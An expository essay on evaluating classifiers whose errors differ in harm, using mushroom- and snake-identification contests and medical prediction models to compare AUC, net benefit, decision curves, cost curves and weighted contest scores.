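A mushroom app that flags any mushroom with at least a 1% chance of being poisonous misses fewer poisonous ones than an app that waits for 10%, but it raises more false alarms. Doctors have faced the same choice with blood tests and X-rays for decades, so most ways of scoring systems whose errors differ in harm come from medicine. The table below shows results for an invented app with well-calibrated probabilities, tested on 100,000 mushrooms, 4,200 of them poisonous. The last column follows FungiCLEF in counting a missed poisonous mushroom as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

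| Flag above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous misses | False alarms | Poison cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 99.5% | 1,680 | 479 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 85% | 96% | 630 | 3,832 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 97% | 80% | 126 | 19,160 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 40% | 21 | 57,480 | 0.60 |

### Moving the threshold

Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. At a very high threshold the app flags nothing, so its point is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right, reaching the top right corner when the app flags everything. Random guessing would follow the diagonal, and a perfect system would pass through the top left corner.

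The best point on the curve depends on the prevalence and on how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful and the prevalence is 4.2%, one point of sensitivity is worth 4.4 points of specificity. Lowering the app's threshold from 10% to 1% is therefore worthwhile, since it gains 12 points of sensitivity and loses 16 of specificity, but the next step loses 40 points of specificity for a gain of 2.5 in sensitivity, which is too little to justify it.

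Researchers often pick the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Of the four thresholds in the table, 10% has the highest index, but its poison cost is twice that of the 1% threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) advises against the index. The index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, and the best threshold under that assumption equals the prevalence. For these mushrooms, that implies a cost ratio of about 23, which comes from the prevalence and not from anyone's judgment of the harms.

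### Why a larger area can mean a worse system

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen dangerous item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It can be calculated without choosing a threshold or weighting misses against false alarms, which is probably why it is popular.

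The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, doctors following the model would withhold advanced surgery even from women who almost certainly had cancer, but the AUC would stay at 0.91.

Even with good probabilities, the AUC can be higher for the wrong system when two ROC curves cross. Here are two more invented apps, each at the threshold with the lowest poison cost. To keep the arithmetic simple, each ROC curve is two straight lines joining this point to the bottom-left and top-right corners.

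| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 98% | 80% |
| Poison cost at 4.2% prevalence | 0.44 | 0.23 |

App A recognises most poisonous mushrooms with hardly any false alarms, but it can barely tell the remaining tenth from edible ones. App B is less precise but misses very few poisonous mushrooms. Its ROC curve is higher than App A's only at false-alarm rates above about 18%, but a forager should use it in that range, where it does about half as much harm as App A.

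Crossings like this are common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, explains that developers usually improve a classifier in small steps, so they compare similar systems, and one of these is rarely better than the other along the whole curve. He cites a 1998 comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, in which only one dataset had a classifier that was best along the whole curve.

Flores and colleagues found a medical case in which both AUC and the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, would have led a clinic to choose the wrong model. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines disagree on whether "high" starts at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of four models that predict the risk, a logistic regression had the best AUC, 0.606. A model that the researchers had trained with a 2% threshold in mind had an AUC of only 0.591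 and by far the worst Brier score. For thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, however, its average cost was about a fifth lower than that of any other model. None of the four ranks women well by risk, so the example is weak evidence of how large such reversals usually are.

Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting the AUC. They reject the common complaint that it misleads when the dangerous class is rare, arguing that it properly measures ranking. But they add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, a point often missed when a developer advertises "an AUC of 0.95".

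### What a "harmless" answer is worth

Sensitivity is measured on mushrooms already known to be poisonous, but a forager has only the app's answer and wants to know how often mushrooms given that answer are poisonous. The negative predictive value is the share of "harmless" answers that are right, and the positive predictive value is the share of "dangerous" answers that are right. Both depend on prevalence, the share of mushrooms that are poisonous. The next table keeps the first app at its 1% threshold, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 80%, and varies only the prevalence.

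| Share of mushrooms that are poisonous | Poisonous among those it passes | Poisonous among those it flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (hobbyists' photographs) | 1 in 5,300 | 2.4% |
| 4.2% (the contest) | 1 in 610 | 18% |
| 50% (a poisoning clinic) | 1 in 28 | 83% |

In all three settings, a "harmless" answer reduces the odds of poison by the same factor:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

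Here the factor is 0.03/0.80, so an answer of "harmless" divides the odds of poison by about 27. That is enough for a hobbyist, whose mushrooms were mostly safe to begin with, but in the clinic it leaves a 3.6% chance of poison. At a cost ratio of 100, a mushroom with more than a 1% chance of being poisonous is too dangerous to eat, so nobody in the clinic should act on the app's "harmless". The clinic would do better to treat every mushroom as poisonous, or to adjust the app's probabilities to the prevalence of poisonous mushrooms in the clinic before applying the threshold.

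Like accuracy, the negative predictive value can be high for a system that labels every case "harmless", so a developer who quotes it should also give the prevalence.

Researchers tested the ADNEX model on 894 women about to have surgery, 434 of whom turned out to have a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model put 316 women in the low-risk group, and 20 of them (about 1 in 16) had cancer. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how bad it is to give a woman with cancer the more conservative operation.

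### Net benefit

Doctors can state that judgement as a probability, using the threshold approach that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out in a 1980 paper. A doctor who can't run any more tests should treat when the probability of disease is above the harm-minimising threshold from the previous section. If a further test is available, there are two thresholds, and the doctor should test when the probability falls between them, much like referring a doubtful mushroom to an expert.

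In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the idea into a score. For a threshold probability *p* and a test set of *N* cases,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

True positives are the dangerous items the system catches, and false positives are its false alarms. *Decision curve analysis* explains that the threshold determines both which cases the system flags and how much weight each false alarm gets. At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 1/9, because a doctor who acts at 10% accepts up to nine needless interventions for each necessary one.

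At that threshold ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones. Its net benefit is

$$\frac{414}{894} - \frac{164}{894} \times \frac{1}{9} = 0.44$$

A net benefit of 0.44 means little without a comparison, since the highest possible value is the prevalence, here 0.49. Giving all 894 women the advanced operation would have a net benefit of 0.43. Using the model instead spares 296 women a needless advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as nine needless operations, sparing those 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 cancers, for a net gain of about 13. This small advantage depends on how heavily a missed cancer is weighted. If it were as bad as 20 needless operations, the same division of the women into high and low risk would do more harm than giving everyone the advanced operation.

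The formula accounts for misses without a separate term for them. The number of dangerous items in the test set is fixed, so each additional one the system catches is one fewer it misses.

### Decision curves

When doctors disagree about the threshold, the evaluator can plot the net benefit at each plausible value, which gives a decision curve. The plot always includes two reference policies, which are "treat all" and "treat none" in medicine and "flag everything" and "flag nothing" for mushrooms. A system that doesn't beat both at a given threshold is useless there, however good its AUC. The table below gives a few points on the invented app's curve, in net poisonous mushrooms caught per 1,000 submitted.

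| Threshold | False alarms accepted per catch | App | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20.4 | −916 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 31.4 | −64 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 38.8 | 32.3 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 0 |

Flagging nothing always scores 0, because it catches nothing and raises no false alarms. Flagging everything scores higher than that once the threshold falls below the prevalence, which is 4.2% here. At a threshold of 1%, the app beats flagging everything by 6.5 mushrooms per 1,000. At 0.1% it is only just ahead, so someone who would choose that threshold would lose little by not picking mushrooms at all.

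Doctors often find these plots hard to read. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest renaming the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference". A patient who worries more about the disease than about the treatment looks at the left of the plot, where the thresholds are low, and one who worries more about the treatment looks further right. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician at the 5% threshold would accept up to 19 needless advanced operations per cancer, and one at 40% would accept up to 1.5. The model beat both policies across this range when the threshold was set to match each preference, so clinicians don't need to agree on a threshold before using it.

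Decision curves are now common in medical research. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports more than 3,400 PubMed results for the phrase in 2022 alone. Decision curves can help when the usual scores conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy, one with an AUC of 0.67 but somewhat inaccurate probabilities, and the other with an AUC of 0.61. The AUC can't show whether the first model's better ranking makes up for its worse probabilities, but net benefit depends on both.

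### FungiCLEF 2024 against the two policies

FungiCLEF's poison cost is net benefit on a different scale. At 100 to 1 the weight on a false alarm is 1/100, and the share of true positives equals the prevalence minus the share of misses. Substituting both into the formula gives

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{prevalence} - \frac{\text{poison cost}}{100}$$

Flores and colleagues prove the general version for any cost ratio. The organisers didn't publish results for the reference policies, but these can be calculated with the equation and added to the contest's results. The prevalence in the private test set is also unpublished, so the table assumes 4.2%, the share that Tan and colleagues counted among the validation images.

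| Entry or policy | Poison cost | Net benefit per 1,000 mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 0 | 42.0 |
| Tan and colleagues (lowest poison cost) | 0.072 | 41.3 |
| Official baseline | 0.651 | 35.5 |
| Always "poisonous" | about 0.96 | 32.4 |
| Chiu and colleagues (official entry) | 1.604 | 26.0 |
| Always "edible" | about 4.2 | 0 |

The baseline is a standard image classifier that Picek and colleagues supplied as a starting point for contestants. They call it weak, and it gets half the species wrong, yet it beats both policies. Chiu and colleagues' entry does worse than a program that calls every mushroom poisonous, but the organisers mention that the team had trouble submitting its work. A later version, with a cost of 0.129, would have beaten both policies comfortably.

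Most of these comparisons don't depend much on the assumed prevalence. Calling everything poisonous scores 1 minus the prevalence, which can't exceed 1, so an entry that scores 1.604 does worse on any test set. The baseline would do worse than calling everything poisonous only if more than 35% of the mushrooms were poisonous. The score for always answering "edible" is much less certain because it is 100 times the prevalence. If only 2% of the private observations were poisonous, it would be 2 instead of 4.2.

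The net benefit column makes the entries look closer than they are, because always answering "poisonous" already achieves 77% of the maximum. Flores and colleagues mention skill scores, which set a perfect system at 100% and a naive baseline at 0%. With "always poisonous" as the naive baseline, Tan and colleagues' system scores 92%, the official baseline 32% and Chiu and colleagues' entry −67%.

The result also depends on the ratio of 100. Over roughly 4,480 private observations, the official baseline's score comes to about 2,900 points, so it missed at most 29 of perhaps 190 poisonous mushrooms. If it missed 29, flagging everything would be better at any ratio above about 150. Tan and colleagues' system missed at most three, and with three misses it would still be better than flagging everything up to a ratio of about 1,400. Most foragers presumably think dying is more than 150 times as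 bad as losing a basket of mushrooms, so the baseline may not be useful to them.

### When people dispute the cost ratio

A decision curve covers a range of cost ratios but only one prevalence. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, combine the two in a single horizontal axis. For a prevalence *π* and a cost ratio *r*, the position on the axis is

$$x = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi)}$$

and the height of a system is its expected cost as a share of the worst possible cost:

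$$y = (1 - \text{sensitivity})\,x + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - x)$$

At a fixed threshold this is a straight line from the false-alarm rate on the left to the miss rate on the right. The two reference policies are the diagonals. A system is worth using only where its line runs below both, which Drummond and Holte call its operating range. For the invented app at its 1% threshold, the range runs from *x* = 0.17 to *x* = 0.96. This corresponds to cost ratios from about 5 to about 600 at 4.2% prevalence. At a cost ratio of 100, it corresponds to a prevalence between 0.2% and 21%, and the poisoning clinic is outside that range.

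Researchers can easily overlook this limit. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced a published comparison of cost-sensitive learning methods on one of its datasets. The original author had tested ratios up to 10 to 1 on that dataset. At 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, the systems Drummond and Holte trained by oversampling or undersampling did worse than giving every case the same answer. The original study didn't report the costs of giving every case the same answer, so readers couldn't have discovered this from its tables.

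Each threshold has its own line, and if the threshold can move, the cost curve follows the lowest line at each point. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Brier Curves*, object that this is too optimistic, because it assumes that the user always knows the best threshold. They would set the threshold from the costs and treat the system's probabilities as correct, so that poor calibration raises the curve. For ADNEX, the proper threshold at a cost ratio of 9 to 1 is 10%, but the cost on the test data was lowest at 6%, because the model's probabilities were too low. There were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A cost curve would use ADNEX's cost at the 6% threshold, which a doctor following the guideline wouldn't use.

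The plot is also hard to read for mushrooms. At 4.2% prevalence, ratios from 100 to 1,000 fall between *x* = 0.81 and *x* = 0.98, so the most important comparisons are crowded near the right-hand edge.

Hand's H-measure gives a single number even when the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm is uncertain. It averages the lowest achievable loss over a range of ratios, with fixed weights. Hand designed it to replace the AUC, which he found is also such an average, but with weights that depend on the distribution of the classifier's scores. Comparing two apps by AUC can therefore mean assuming a different harm from a miss for each app, although a death cap does the same damage whichever app misses it. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

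In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that Hand's result holds only if users choose the best threshold for each cost ratio. If a user instead sets the threshold to the score of a random test case, the expected cost falls linearly as the AUC rises, with the same weights for every classifier. But with thresholds chosen this way, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) similarly defends the AUC for users who decide in advance what share of cases to flag. This fits an expert who has time to check 50 mushrooms a day and wants the 50 most suspicious, but a forager can throw away as many as necessary, so Hand's objection seems right for foragers.

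Hand's own H measure has a different problem in its default weights. The original weights follow a symmetrical Beta(2,2) distribution, centred on misses and false alarms being equally harmful. Half of the weight goes to ratios below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 0.03% goes to ratios above 100. With those weights, how a system classifies death caps has almost no effect on its score. Hand revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), and he has always advised researchers who have views about the relative harms to use their own weights. Flach and colleagues show that H is a variation on the area under the cost curve, and they consider that area simpler and more intuitive. At 4.2% prevalence, the area gives about 19% of the weight to ratios above 100, which is better for this purpose, although nobody chose that range of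 ratios.

Flores and colleagues let the evaluator choose the range and ignore everything outside it. This is how they compared the breast cancer models. For thresholds between *a* and *b*, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\left[\text{mean}\,\big(y - \text{clip}(s)\big)^2 - \text{mean}\,\big(y - \text{clip}(y)\big)^2\right]$$

where *s* is the stated probability, *y* is 1 for a dangerous item and 0 for a harmless one, and "clip" moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. An error in the probabilities then counts only if it could change a decision that someone might plausibly face.

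For cost ratios from 50 to 1,000, the thresholds run from about 2% down to 0.1%. This formula weights those thresholds evenly, so half the weight falls on ratios between 50 and 96. Flores and colleagues also give a version based on log loss, which spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, so half falls on ratios below about 224. The second version is probably better for deadly species, because it doesn't favour the low ratios chosen by the people who worry least about them. Both versions require probabilities that can be taken at face value, so an evaluator who sees only an app's final answers can't use either.

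### Requiring a minimum sensitivity

Many studies limit misses instead of using a cost ratio. They fix a sensitivity, such as 95%, and report the system's specificity at that level. Regulators also set such targets, as described in the discussion of release. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children*, which uses a light sensor's pulse readings to predict deaths, set its threshold to identify at least 80% of high-risk children and also reported decision curves.

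Van Calster and colleagues argue that a demand to find 90% of cancers, though it sounds reasonable, has no basis in decision theory, because the same demand can imply very different thresholds. For the invented app, the implied trade-off between catches and false alarms varies with prevalence. If 4.2% of mushrooms are poisonous, raising the required sensitivity from 97% to 99.5% makes sense only if one more catch is worth at least 365 false alarms. If only 0.5% are poisonous, the figure is about 3,200, even though missing a death cap is just as harmful.

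The method also makes the result depend on very few specimens. In a test with 200 poisonous mushrooms, a sensitivity of 97% allows six misses and 99.5% allows one. Whether the developer can report a specificity of 80% or 40% then depends on five mushrooms, and one wrong label among them could change the figure a lot. If the developer picks the threshold on the test set, the system is guaranteed to reach the target sensitivity there. The threshold therefore has to come from other data, and the report should give the sensitivity that the system achieved on the test set.

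A single expected cost can also make a dangerous system look good if its false-alarm rate is low and the cost ratio is too small. It also changes with the mix of cases, even when the system doesn't. The invented app has a poison cost of 0.32 at 4.2% prevalence, 0.21 at 0.5% and 1.6 in the clinic. Someone comparing published costs from two datasets could easily prefer the worse system because its test set had fewer poisonous mushrooms. Specificity at a fixed sensitivity doesn't depend on prevalence, provided the species within each group stay the same. It is the better summary when the developer doesn't know where people will use the system, or when there is no agreed cost ratio. Once the setting and a range of ratios are known, expected cost is better because it counts the harm people will suffer.

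Medical guidance now leans towards measures of harm. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures against two tests. The first was whether a measure's expected score is best when the probabilities are correct, and the second was whether it either weighs the harms of errors properly or leaves them out entirely. Seventeen measures passed both tests. F1, which is popular in machine learning, was the only one to fail both. When the researchers corrected ADNEX's probabilities, its accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got markedly worse, although the model had become more trustworthy. They recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities for each outcome. Sensitivity and specificity may be added as descriptive measures. The 2026 reporting guidance *TRIAGE* also calls for measures of ranking, calibration and clinical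 usefulness, with reasons for the choice.

Flores and colleagues surveyed machine learning conference papers and found that fewer than 15% of those on two-class classifiers used the Brier score, log loss or a similar measure that rewards accurate probabilities.

An evaluator of mushroom or snake apps should probably report confidence intervals for net benefit, which departs from the medical advice. Van Calster and colleagues recommend intervals for everything except measures of clinical usefulness, where statisticians disagree about whether they help. One argument for leaving them out is that a doctor has to choose some policy, and should choose the one with the highest expected benefit. But a forager can decline to use the app, and the evaluator should show how uncertain its advantage over flagging everything is when that whole advantage depends on the app having missed three cases instead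 of six.

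## Choosing between models: when the ranking changes

Choosing between systems is easy when the most accurate one also does the least harm. But among the top five teams in FungiCLEF 2024, the three with the fewest wrong names had the three highest poison costs.

| Team | Species error | Poison cost | Rank by error | Rank by poison cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack-etheredge (Etheredge) | 0.244 | 0.163 | 1 | 3 |
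| chirmy | 0.269 | 0.415 | 2 | 4 |
| TingTing1999 | 0.275 | 0.438 | 3 | 5 |
| IES (Wolf and colleagues) | 0.311 | 0.090 | 4 | 2 |
| upupup (Tan and colleagues) | 0.390 | 0.072 | 5 | 1 |

IES won because the contest ranked teams on the sum of the two columns. It would have come fourth of these five on accuracy alone. The second most accurate entry, chirmy, had a poison cost 4.6 times the winner's. The entry with the lowest poison cost, upupup, got 39% of the names wrong.

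### Where the lead changes hands

Adding the two columns is only one way to combine them. Another user might care more about poison or more about names, so let the poison cost have a weight *w*:

$$\text{score}(w) = \text{species error} + w \times \text{poison cost}$$

A dangerous miss adds 100*w* points to the score, where *w* is a weight officially set to 1, and a wrong name adds 1 point. A user whose weight is 2 would therefore accept about 200 wrong names to avoid one dangerous miss.

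Each team's score is a straight line that starts at its species error and rises at a rate equal to its poison cost. Two teams tie where their lines cross. For jack-etheredge and IES,

$$0.244 + 0.163w = 0.311 + 0.090w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.067}{0.073} \approx 0.92$$

and for IES and upupup,

$$0.311 + 0.090w = 0.390 + 0.072w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.079}{0.018} \approx 4.4$$

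| Weight | Wrong names per dangerous miss | jack-etheredge | IES | upupup | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.311 | 0.390 | jack-etheredge |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.426 | jack-etheredge |
| 1 | 100 | 0.407 | 0.401 | 0.462 | IES |
| 2 | 200 | 0.570 | 0.491 | 0.534 | IES |
| 5 | 500 | 1.059 | 0.761 | 0.750 | upupup |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.874 | 1.211 | 1.110 | upupup |

The official weight lies just above the first crossover. If the organisers had chosen 0.9, jack-etheredge would have won the contest.

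The other two teams can't win at any weight, because jack-etheredge beats them on both measures. Second-place chirmy falls behind IES once the weight passes 0.13, the point at which one dangerous miss counts as much as 13 wrong names.

These figures come from Wolf and colleagues' paper, which lists each team's entry with the best combined score. The chart in Picek and colleagues' overview of the contest instead shows each team's best result on each measure, so the results can't be added to get a single entry's score. For IES, it shows an error of 0.276 and a poison cost of 0.081, which sum to 0.357, but no single IES entry did that well. An evaluator who compared teams this way would be choosing based on results that no single system achieved.

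That doesn't explain everything, since the chart gives upupup a combined score of 0.513, worse than the 0.462 of its single entry. The chart's combined scores match those that Etheredge lists for the public part of the test set, so the organisers seem to have labelled public scores as private. The five teams finish in the same order either way, but IES leads by 0.045 in the chart and by only 0.006 on the private part.

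### When is a choice settled?

The same calculation works for any shortlist. The evaluator first drops every system that another one beats on both measures, then plots each remaining system's score against the weight and marks which line is lowest over each range of weights. The evaluator then asks the intended users how many wrong names they would accept to avoid one dangerous miss, which gives a plausible range of weights. The choice is settled only if one system has the lowest line across that whole range, and still has it after one or two specimens change from caught to missed.

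Suppose a museum wants to sort photographs for a survey of fungi. Nobody will eat anything based on the answer, so the weight is close to 0 and jack-etheredge is the clear choice. A mushroom club whose members check every find in a field guide might name a range of weights from 0.5 to 2. That range includes a crossover, so the club can't choose a model without thinking harder about its priorities.

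For a forager who relies on the app, a wrong name among edible species does almost no harm. Even 440 such errors seem preferable to one poisonous meal, so the plausible range lies entirely above 4.4, where upupup ranks first. But the test set is so small that a single dangerous miss changes the poison cost by 0.022, which is more than upupup's lead of 0.018 over IES. If IES had made one fewer dangerous miss, it would have beaten upupup on both measures, and upupup would have dropped out of the comparison. If IES had made one more, the first crossover would have moved from 0.92 to 1.3, and jack-etheredge would have won the contest.

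The public part of the test set is a useful check because it has about four times as many observations. Chiu and colleagues report that IES had an error of 0.292 and a poison cost of 0.070 on this part, while jack-etheredge had 0.239 and 0.168. The crossover falls to 0.54, so the official weight is well inside the range that favors IES.

The second crossover disappears, because upupup's best public scores, 0.368 and 0.135, are both worse than those of IES. The difference in poison cost equals about twelve dangerous misses. IES tuned one of its settings on the public part, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. A forager choosing among the five should therefore prefer IES, even though upupup has the lowest poison cost on the private part.

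A late entry can also move the crossovers. The model that Chiu and colleagues submitted after the contest had an error of 0.216 and a poison cost of 0.129 on the private part, both better than jack-etheredge's. On that part, it would beat IES at weights up to 2.4. The organisers write that it did better than the winner, but on the public part IES still leads at the official weight, scoring 0.362 against 0.375. Averaged over the two parts, weighted by size, both systems score about 0.37.

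So the official ranking doesn't show which of these two systems is better. Over the whole test set, Chiu and colleagues' model gets fewer names wrong (about 21%, compared with about 30% for IES), but IES has less than half the poison cost.

### When error and harm agree

The 2023 mushroom contest had a clear winner. The last two columns below give the share of poisonous mushrooms that each team called edible and the share of edible ones that it called poisonous.

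| Team | Species error | Poison cost | Dangerous misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meng18 | 0.249 | 0.153 | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| word2vector | 0.380 | 0.268 | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| stefanwolf | 0.417 | 0.194 | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| SSSAMMMM | 0.467 | 0.412 | 15.5% | 2.4% |

meng18 is best in every column, so it wins at any weight and at any cost ratio. Second and third place do depend on the weight, and change hands at 0.5. With the official weight of 1, stefanwolf came second although it got more names wrong than word2vector.

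This result is much firmer than the one from 2024. In their 2023 overview, Picek and colleagues report a private test set of 45,021 observations, ten times as many as the following year. The four poison costs fit the published rates if about 2.5% of those observations, or roughly 1,130, were poisonous. On that basis, word2vector missed about 110 of them and stefanwolf about 76, a gap that one or two wrong labels couldn't reverse.

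The same arithmetic shows that one sentence in the overview swaps the two error rates. It gives the teams' dangerous misses as 2–2.5% and describes the false alarms as relatively high, but the costs work out only with the rates in the table. A reader who relied on that sentence would think the systems missed less than half as many poisonous mushrooms as they did.

Publishing the two rates separately also lets readers apply their own cost ratio. stefanwolf has a lower poison cost than word2vector at practically any ratio above 1. Readers can't make the same check for 2024, because the organisers published only the combined cost.

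### Snakes in India and Central America

SnakeCLEF has two harm-weighted scores. One is the total of the penalty points, from 1 for confusing two harmless species to 5 for calling a venomous snake harmless. The other is a percentage that combines macro F1 with the rates of the four kinds of confusion:

$$M = \frac{F_1 + (100 - C_{hh}) + 2(100 - C_{hv}) + 2(100 - C_{vv}) + 5(100 - C_{vh})}{11}$$

Here $C_{vh}$ is the percentage of venomous snakes called harmless, $C_{hv}$ is the percentage of harmless snakes called venomous, and the other two are confusions within a group. The 2023 and 2024 overviews print the formula without the subtractions, but a perfect system can score 100% only with them. Both overviews define the penalty total as Track 1 and the percentage as Track 2, then swap the track numbers when they report results, though the units show which metric is meant.

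The top three teams of 2023, as Picek and colleagues report them, were these.

| Team | Macro F1 | Percentage score | Penalty total | India | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBracke | 61.4% | 90.5% | 1,409 | 1,170 | 239 |
| word2vector | 53.6% | 91.4% | 908 | 648 | 260 |
| BAOfanting | 46.7% | 88.3% | 1,613 | 1,363 | 250 |

BBracke had the best macro F1, but word2vector won on both harm-weighted scores. Macro F1 makes up only one eleventh of the percentage score, so BBracke's 7.8-point lead in F1 gave it an advantage of just 0.7 points there. Word2vector's system often labelled uncertain cases "venomous", and the organisers suggest that this caution put it ahead.

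Caution probably explains only part of word2vector's advantage, because all of that advantage came from India. In Central America, word2vector had the highest penalty total of the three models. Macro F1 also counts every species equally, while the penalty total counts every snake, so a few common Indian species could account for much of the difference. Accuracy counts every snake too and would help separate the two explanations, but the overview doesn't give it.

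The better system also depends on where people use it. Word2vector's penalty per snake was 0.27 in India and 0.19 in Central America, while BBracke's was 0.49 and 0.17. BBracke would do less harm overall only if more than 93% of the snakes came from Central America. A hospital in Costa Rica meets that condition, but the difference there is only 21 penalty points over 1,370 snakes, about the penalty for four dangerous misses, so the hospital could reasonably choose either system.

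In 2024 there was no such reversal. Picek and colleagues ranked nine teams and a baseline, and the two harm-weighted scores put all ten in the same order. For the top five teams and the baseline, the order was also the same in India, Central America and southern Africa. The leading team, upupup, scored 83.6% with 1,840 penalty points, and jack-etheredge came second with 80.0% and 2,481. (The overall totals can't be sums of the regional ones, since upupup has 1,844 points in India alone, but the order is the same in both.)

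This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two scores use nearly the same weights and would be expected to agree. The overview also has no table of accuracy or macro F1 to compare them with. Also, every wrong name adds only 1 to 5 points, so a system with many fewer errors will nearly always have a lower total. In the mushroom contest, a wrong name can add from 1 to 101 points to the combined score, so an accurate system can lose much more easily.

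The rankings may also agree for a better reason. The organisers report that separating venomous from harmless species during training raised macro F1 along with the harm-weighted scores. When better training reduces every kind of error, the rankings should converge. They diverge when teams have similar models but choose different thresholds.

### Gaming the score

A cost matrix is there for developers to tune their systems to, and tuning becomes gaming only when the score improves but the user is no safer. FungiCLEF's rule that "unknown" counts as edible made such gaming easy. When Etheredge stopped his system from answering "unknown" whenever its best guess was poisonous, the combined score of one set of models improved from 0.673 to 0.421 (lower is better). That improvement is about four times the gap between first and third place on the private part, yet a forager who doesn't eat unidentified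 mushrooms would have thrown away the same ones before and after the change.

The same rule may have distorted the table of five teams. Before the change, Etheredge's models had a poison cost of 0.444 on the public part, close to chirmy's 0.415 and TingTing1999's 0.438 on the private part. If those two teams also answered "unknown" for many poisonous mushrooms, their entries are less dangerous than their scores make them look. This is only a guess, because the overview doesn't describe their methods, but an evaluator should rescore the "unknown" answers before rejecting a system like chirmy's.

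Over-flagging is the other obvious way to game the score. A simple test is to calculate the score of a constant answer. A program that labels every snake as one venomous species gets about 55% on SnakeCLEF's percentage score, because it never calls a venomous snake harmless. Four of the nine teams in 2024 scored less than that. The worst possible score is about 27%, not the 0% given in the overviews, so a score of 40% is much worse than it sounds.

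In the mushroom contest, a program that always names the same poisonous species misidentifies nearly every mushroom, so adding the species error raises its score from 0.96 to 1.95. That is much worse than the official baseline's score of about 1.15.

The species error does less to restrain a system that flags selectively. Let *P* be the total probability of all poisonous species, *q* the probability of the leading edible species and *p* that of the leading poisonous one. Under the combined score, the poisonous answer has the lower expected penalty when

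$$101P > 1 + q - p$$

Without the species error, the right-hand side is 1. If the photograph leaves only one edible and one poisonous candidate, the threshold rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. If the photograph is so blurred that no species has a probability above a few percent, the threshold hardly changes. The added term therefore helps preserve names to which the system gives a fairly high probability, but does little to reduce false alarms on doubtful photographs.

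The contestants' own experiments support this. Wolf and colleagues' rule for moving poisonous species up the ranking was worth the trade-off at any weight above 0.06, and Tan and colleagues' threshold was worth it at any weight above 0.09. The official weight was 1, so species error would not have deterred either team.

The penalty for a false alarm did more to limit over-flagging. With a poison cost of 0.072, upupup raised false alarms on at most 7% of the private observations, even if it missed nothing.

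### A death cap in fifth place

The organisers dropped the harm-weighted ranking after 2024. LifeCLEF, the programme that runs these contests, lists Recall@5 (top-5 accuracy) as the main measure on its task page for the 2025 contest on rare species. The data still recorded whether each species was toxic, but toxicity did not affect the score.

Suppose the photograph shows a death cap, and three systems return these lists.

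| First guess | Other four guesses | Recall@5 | Poison cost of the first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible species | Three edible species, then the death cap | correct | 100 |
| Death cap | Four edible species | correct | 0 |
| Destroying angel | Four other deadly species | wrong | 0 |

The first two lists score the same, although a forager who trusts the first guess would eat the mushroom in one case and discard it in the other. The third list counts as an error, yet every name on it is a reason not to eat the mushroom.

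Janouskova and colleagues defend Recall@5 on the grounds that experts can use a shortlist, and an expert who will examine the specimen anyway only needs the right name to be on it. A cautious forager could also use the list, by discarding any specimen whose list includes a deadly species. But Recall@5 gives developers no reason to support that use. If the fifth place could go to either an edible species with a probability of 3% or a deadly one with a probability of 2%, listing the edible one gives the better expected score.

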